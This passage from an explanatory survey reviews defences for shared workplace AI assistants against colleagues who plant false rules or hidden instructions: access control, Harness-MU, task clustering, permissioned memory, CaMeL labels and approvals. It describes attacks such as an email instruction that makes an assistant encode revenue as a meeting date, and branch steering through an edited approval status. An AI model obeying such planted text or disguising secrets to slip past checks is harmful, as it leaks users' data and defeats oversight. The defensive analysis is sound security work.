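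If accidents are much more common than attacks in offices, an attacker like Tom may escape punishment even when he can be identified. Suppose 19 out of 20 misleading rules in a shared assistant are honest mistakes, and Tom's rule looks just like the others. A manager who punished every author would be wrong 95% of the time, so a sensible manager would punish almost none of them, and Tom could expect the same leniency.

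## Which protections work when the attacker has valid credentials?

If a manager can't tell Tom's false rule from an honest mistake, the company has to limit what the rule can do. Tom's login shows whose account wrote the wiki page, but it doesn't authorize using the page to control Priya's assistant. Ordinary permission settings don't cover this kind of authorization, because text on a page couldn't trigger actions on anyone's behalf before assistants started reading it.

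*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates information that helps an assistant carry out a decision from the authority to make that decision. In one example, a user allows an assistant to send a report to a partner's contact. The assistant can get the contact's name from a trusted directory, because the name only fills in a detail of what the user has already allowed. But if a document contains an instruction to copy in somebody else, following it would widen the permission, and the document can't authorize that, no matter who wrote it.

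Credentials can also lose limits before they reach the service that checks them. Suppose the user allows the assistant to send one summary to one person, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service will correctly find the credential valid and deliver the summary to any recipient.

Protecting Priya means keeping Tom from learning the price she discussed with her manager (secrecy) and keeping his false figure out of her email to the supplier (correctness). Many protections do only one of these, and most of them also stop the assistant from doing some useful work.

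### Content that everyone involved may read

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule for secrecy called participant-aware access control. Before the assistant gives the model a document, it checks that everyone taking part in the exchange may read it. If $P$ is the set of participants and $\mathrm{ACL}(D)$ is the list of people who may read document $D$, then $D$ may enter the model's input only if

$$P \subseteq \mathrm{ACL}(D).$$

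In the email leak described earlier, Bob hid an instruction that made Alice's assistant encode a revenue figure as a meeting date. Suppose that Bob is a colleague and that the assistant finds three documents while drafting Alice's reply:

| Document | Who may read it | If Alice reviews the draft | If the assistant sends the reply itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X timetable | Alice and Bob | Included | Included |
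| Project X revenue | Alice | Left out unless she consents | Left out |
| Team page about meetings, edited by Bob | Everyone | Included | Included |

If the model can't access the revenue file, it has no figure to encode. This is a much more reliable protection than a filter because the company doesn't have to detect Bob's instruction or recognise the code.

The consent exception is weaker, because the attack can still work if Alice agrees to the use of the revenue file, thinking the reply needs the figure. Her approval of the draft isn't enough, since she would see only a proposal to meet on 7 May. She has to consent to the use of the file in a reply to Bob, so the request should name both the file and Bob.

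The rule does not protect against the third document. Suppose Bob falsely writes on the team page that the finance director no longer attends Project X meetings. Everyone can read the page, so it passes the check, and the assistant may leave her off the invitation. A false instruction passes most easily when its author publishes it to the whole company, and it then also reaches the most assistants.

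The assistant becomes less useful as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient could open a random 60% of the files that the assistant found for Alice, the assistant could use 60% of them in a reply to one person but only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ in a reply to five. Colleagues' permissions overlap, so the real loss would usually be smaller. In a shared document, everybody with read access counts as a recipient, so an assistant editing a page open to the whole company could use only material that the whole company can read. Replies to a supplier could use little beyond the existing correspondence unless Priya consented to more.

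Bhatt and colleagues do not measure this cost. Microsoft has deployed their approach in Copilot Tuning, a product that further trains models on a company's own documents. An employee may use one of these models only if they may read every document used in that training. This deployment does not show how the rule would perform in an email assistant. The guarantee also depends on correct permission lists, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge can contain mistakes and change over time.

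### Harness-MU

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move more of the decisions out of the model. Their system surrounds the model with hooks, which are pieces of software that run at fixed points before and after it generates a reply. It has four parts:

- *Gatekeeper*: ordinary code reads the organisation's policy and records each user's authority and permissions before any model runs.
- *Mediator*: a language model receives those records and plans how to treat each user, for example by granting a request or by refusing and offering other help.
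- *Workers*: separate model calls write the reply to each user. Each Worker receives one person's conversation, so Tom's messages do not enter the input for Priya's reply.
- *ComplianceChecker*: ordinary code inspects each reply. If it finds protected text that the recipient may not see, it substitutes a fixed refusal.

When users' instructions conflict, the person with the highest authority wins. The Mediator may still accept a junior person's request if it is compatible with the senior person's. For example, a letter can't end with both "Yours sincerely" and "Best regards", but it can use the senior person's ending and the junior person's bullet points. The ComplianceChecker then checks the result and sends it back for correction if it fails.

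Fan and colleagues used Muses-Bench, which tests whether models apply stated permissions and ranks, to compare the system with a single agent that handled everyone together. The table gives percentages without and with Harness-MU.

| Model | Privacy | Authorised requests met | Senior person's requirements met in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
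| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The perfect privacy scores were practically guaranteed, because the ComplianceChecker and the benchmark use the same test. The benchmark counts a leak when a reply to an unauthorised user contains a protected piece of text, ignoring capital letters. The ComplianceChecker runs the same search and removes any reply that contains the text. A secret disguised as a meeting date would pass both. Fan and colleagues list disguised leaks among the problems that future versions should address.

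Separate Workers seem to have done almost nothing for privacy. Before the final check, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2%, barely above the ordinary agent's 92.6%, and the other three models scored slightly lower than they had without Harness-MU. Some Workers evidently had protected text in their input when they wrote to people who should not see it. Applying the participant rule to each Worker's input would keep the secret from the model, so the disguise would not matter.

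The gains in useful work are more convincing. The system met far more authorised requests with all four models, and the final check never blocked a legitimate answer. However, it used about 152,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per scenario, compared with 30,000 for the single agent. It was still slightly faster, at 131 seconds instead of 148, because the Workers ran in parallel.

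The protection for correctness is narrower. The Mediator is a language model instructed not to change anyone's rank, so precedence still depends partly on a prompt. The checks on instructions cover things that code can verify, such as length, wording and punctuation, but there is no comparable check for whether Tom's price is right. The results also do not cover an assistant that sends email or changes records, because Fan and colleagues left tools that act on other systems for future work.

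All of this assumes that the software receives the correct roles and permissions. The Mediator's instructions describe the authorisation data as "ground truth". In an office, somebody has to maintain that data, and an employee whose old role was not removed after moving teams would still have its privileges. Even perfect data helps only against some colleagues. If Tom is Priya's manager, a system that reliably puts senior people's instructions first will also carry out his harmful ones more reliably. If they are equals, rank does not settle whose instructions should come first.

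### Separating people by task

Patlan and colleagues tried a defence called task-based clustering, which groups messages and tool results by task and shows a shared agent only one task's group. When someone first contacts the agent, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether the message belongs to an ongoing task or starts a new one.

No attack succeeded against another group in any of the three test environments. The table shows how GPT-4.1's success on legitimate tasks changed.

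| Environment | Without clustering | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Airline | 46.7% | 44.1% |

In Slack and Airline, the classifier sometimes put people in the wrong group, so they didn't get messages they needed. Slack has only 21 tasks, so its seemingly large fall amounts to about three more failures. The increase in Workspace is about one more success in 40 tasks and may be due to chance.

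Clustering protects secrecy and correctness between groups, because the agent never reads the attacker's messages while serving someone in another group. It protects neither within a group, and a colleague with a grievance against Priya may well work on the same contract.

Tom might also get himself placed in her group, because the classifier assigns people by what they write and he knows enough about the contract to sound as if he belongs. Patlan and colleagues leave attacks aimed at a particular group to future work. A company could reduce this risk by basing the groups on project membership lists instead of the classifier, but it would then have to keep those lists up to date.

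### Memory with permissions and a history

A shared assistant also needs rules for what it remembers. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, divide memory into a private part for each user and a part that users can share. Each entry carries a permanent record of when the system created it, who contributed it, which agents took part and which resources they used. When user $u$ asks agent $a$ a question at time $t$, the agent may retrieve entry $m$ only if

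$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t).$$

The agent answering a user can retrieve a memory only if the user has permission to use every agent that helped create it, and the answering agent has permission to open every resource the memory draws on. If a memory summarises salaries from a personnel database, Priya's project assistant can't retrieve it unless the assistant has permission to open that database. The check uses current permissions, so it also applies to memories saved before a permission ended.

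This protects secrets well, but it lets through Tom's false remark about freight costs. He made it up without using any restricted resource, so $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is empty, and an empty set satisfies the second condition for every agent. An investigator could later use the entry's history to identify him, but the history would not stop the assistant from using what he said.

*AIM* (2026) also puts the secrecy check in the search index, where ordinary software applies it, so a private memory never reaches the model in another user's session, however persuasive the request. Restricting memory can make agents less useful, though. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared-memory agents in 91 long conversations among several people, with 2,218 checks of whether the agents were useful, kept information from the wrong people and forgot it when asked. It found that these three goals were consistently in tension.

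Provenance labels can do more to keep answers correct if the system uses them when choosing what to retrieve. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory entry can carry a trust label and lists the sources and earlier entries it came from. If the company marks Tom's page as untrusted, the system can also identify memories derived from it, including one saved during Priya's session. A search that considers only the text would miss the connection, because a derived entry can look relevant and harmless. But the label can help only after somebody discovers that the page is false.

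### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control extends this idea from stored memories to everything an assistant does with data. CaMeL (2025) is the best-known version for AI agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts the values the program needs from untrusted material. Software runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before any tool acts, the software checks these labels against the organisation's policies.

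*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives these labels a mathematical form. If one value has sources $S_1$ and permitted readers $R_1$, and another has $S_2$ and $R_2$, a value made from both has the label

$$(S_1 \cup S_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2).$$

Suppose a reply combines Bob's email, which he and Alice may read, with a revenue file that only Alice may read. Only Alice may read the reply, so a policy that restricts messages to permitted readers would stop the assistant from sending it to Bob.

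Bhatt and colleagues object that their attack works without changing CaMeL's plan, and that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by disguising the secret. No one appears to have published a direct reply to this objection.

The objection is sound against CaMeL without suitable policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL without policies still separates the two models but does not check where data goes. The objection would also be sound against a policy that searches the text for a revenue figure. It is less convincing against a policy based on permitted readers, because that policy restricts a value according to where it came from. If the assistant derived "7 May" from the revenue file, the date keeps the file's restriction. With that policy, CaMeL comes close to what Bhatt and colleagues want. The main difference is that CaMeL lets the assistant read the file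 and blocks the reply, while their rule keeps the file out of the model's input.

The labels can still miss some leaks. If a plan proposes May when revenue is above $5 million and June otherwise, the month reveals something about revenue even though the program never copied the figure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that it inherits CaMeL's weakness in tracking these implicit flows. Bob could exploit this only if the plan already contained such a choice, because the planner writes the plan before anything reads his email. Retrying a failed plan can also leak a secret if the plan's success depends on it, so the extended system doesn't retry failed plans.

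Labels can stop a document from adding steps to the assistant's plan, but the document can still influence which existing steps the assistant takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering. Suppose Priya tells her assistant to confirm an order if the project page lists it as approved, and to ask the legal team otherwise. Tom changes the order's status on the page to "approved". The assistant follows Priya's plan exactly and confirms an order that nobody approved.

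A policy about sources could prevent this by requiring approvals to come from the approvals system. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies can limit who may receive data and require a tool's input to come from a trusted source. The company has to decide in advance which source it trusts for each kind of fact, because trusting internal documents in general would mean trusting Tom's page too.

CaMeL also starts from a request by one trusted user. When the assistant works for Priya in a shared channel, the developer has to decide whether it should treat Tom's messages as requests or as data. If it treats them as requests, his harmful rule can enter the plan. Treating them only as data prevents him from adding any steps, including legitimate ones that Priya would want the assistant to follow.

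Information-flow control commonly causes that loss of flexibility. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation or release part of a sensitive file, and cautious rules can prevent them from finishing such jobs. If one label covers a model's entire input, a single confidential message can also restrict everything the model writes afterwards. Finer labels reduce this problem, but someone has to decide where one source ends and the next begins.

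CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of this language make it hard to check a plan in advance or give strong guarantees about where information will go, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### Confirmation before the assistant acts

An assistant can ask for Priya's approval before it sends a message, pays an invoice or changes a permission. This can protect both secrecy and correctness, but only if the request gives her enough information to notice a problem. A request that showed only the finished email to the supplier would not reveal that the price came from a page Tom edited on Tuesday. If the request also gave the price's source and the editor's name, she could compare the price with the contract.

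The approval also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. Zhou and Zhang consider a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". Either answer is too short to contain an elaborate injected instruction, but a false "yes" can still release confidential data. If the assistant takes the answer from a page that Tom can edit, he can approve the release himself. The assistant should instead ask the person responsible and record the answer against that person's account.

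Approvals can become invalid before the assistant acts. A recipient may change jobs, or Priya may withdraw her consent while a message is waiting to be sent. A retry can also duplicate an order if the first attempt went through but the assistant received no response. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking whether the permission is still valid and giving every attempt at the same order the same identifier, so that the service can recognise duplicates.

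Frequent approval requests take time, and people may start approving them without reading. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related steps into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. An assistant could then ask Priya once about sending a particular report to a particular supplier, and ask again only if the recipient or the contents changed. Zhou and Zhang also suggest that the assistant try to complete the task within its existing permissions before asking for more. For example, it may be able to answer the supplier without reading Priya's private messages.

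### Review before text becomes authoritative

Priya can't check every page and memory her assistant might use the way she can check a single email. The company could have someone review text before the assistant treats it as a rule. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes one way to organise this. Owners control a shared workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it with their own data without changing the original. When a colleague loads the workspace, their edits stay in a draft and do not affect the published version.

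*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes who may read or write a memory from which memories should become lasting and shared. Review addresses the second question, which ordinary access control leaves open. Tom may be allowed to suggest that the team leave freight out of its totals, but a reviewer could save the suggestion as a rule that applies to only one project and only until the audit closes. The paper relies on earlier research and records from one running system, so it does not establish how many false entries reviewers would catch.

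Reviewing every message would take far too much work, but a company could let assistants search ordinary messages for facts while accepting standing instructions only from a small set of reviewed pages. Assistants would then ignore some useful advice in channels until somebody approved it, and the reviewed pages could become outdated. Summaries can also omit who wrote a statement and whether it came from a reviewed page, so Zhou and Zhang suggest linking every claim to its evidence and to the decisions its source may influence.

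A reviewer is most likely to catch an instruction plainly out of place, such as one that sends Tom copies of other people's files. A wrong supplier price looks like any other price, and if Tom normally maintains the price list, the reviewer may ask him whether it is correct. To catch it, a second person would have to compare the price with the signed contract or another record that Tom can't edit.
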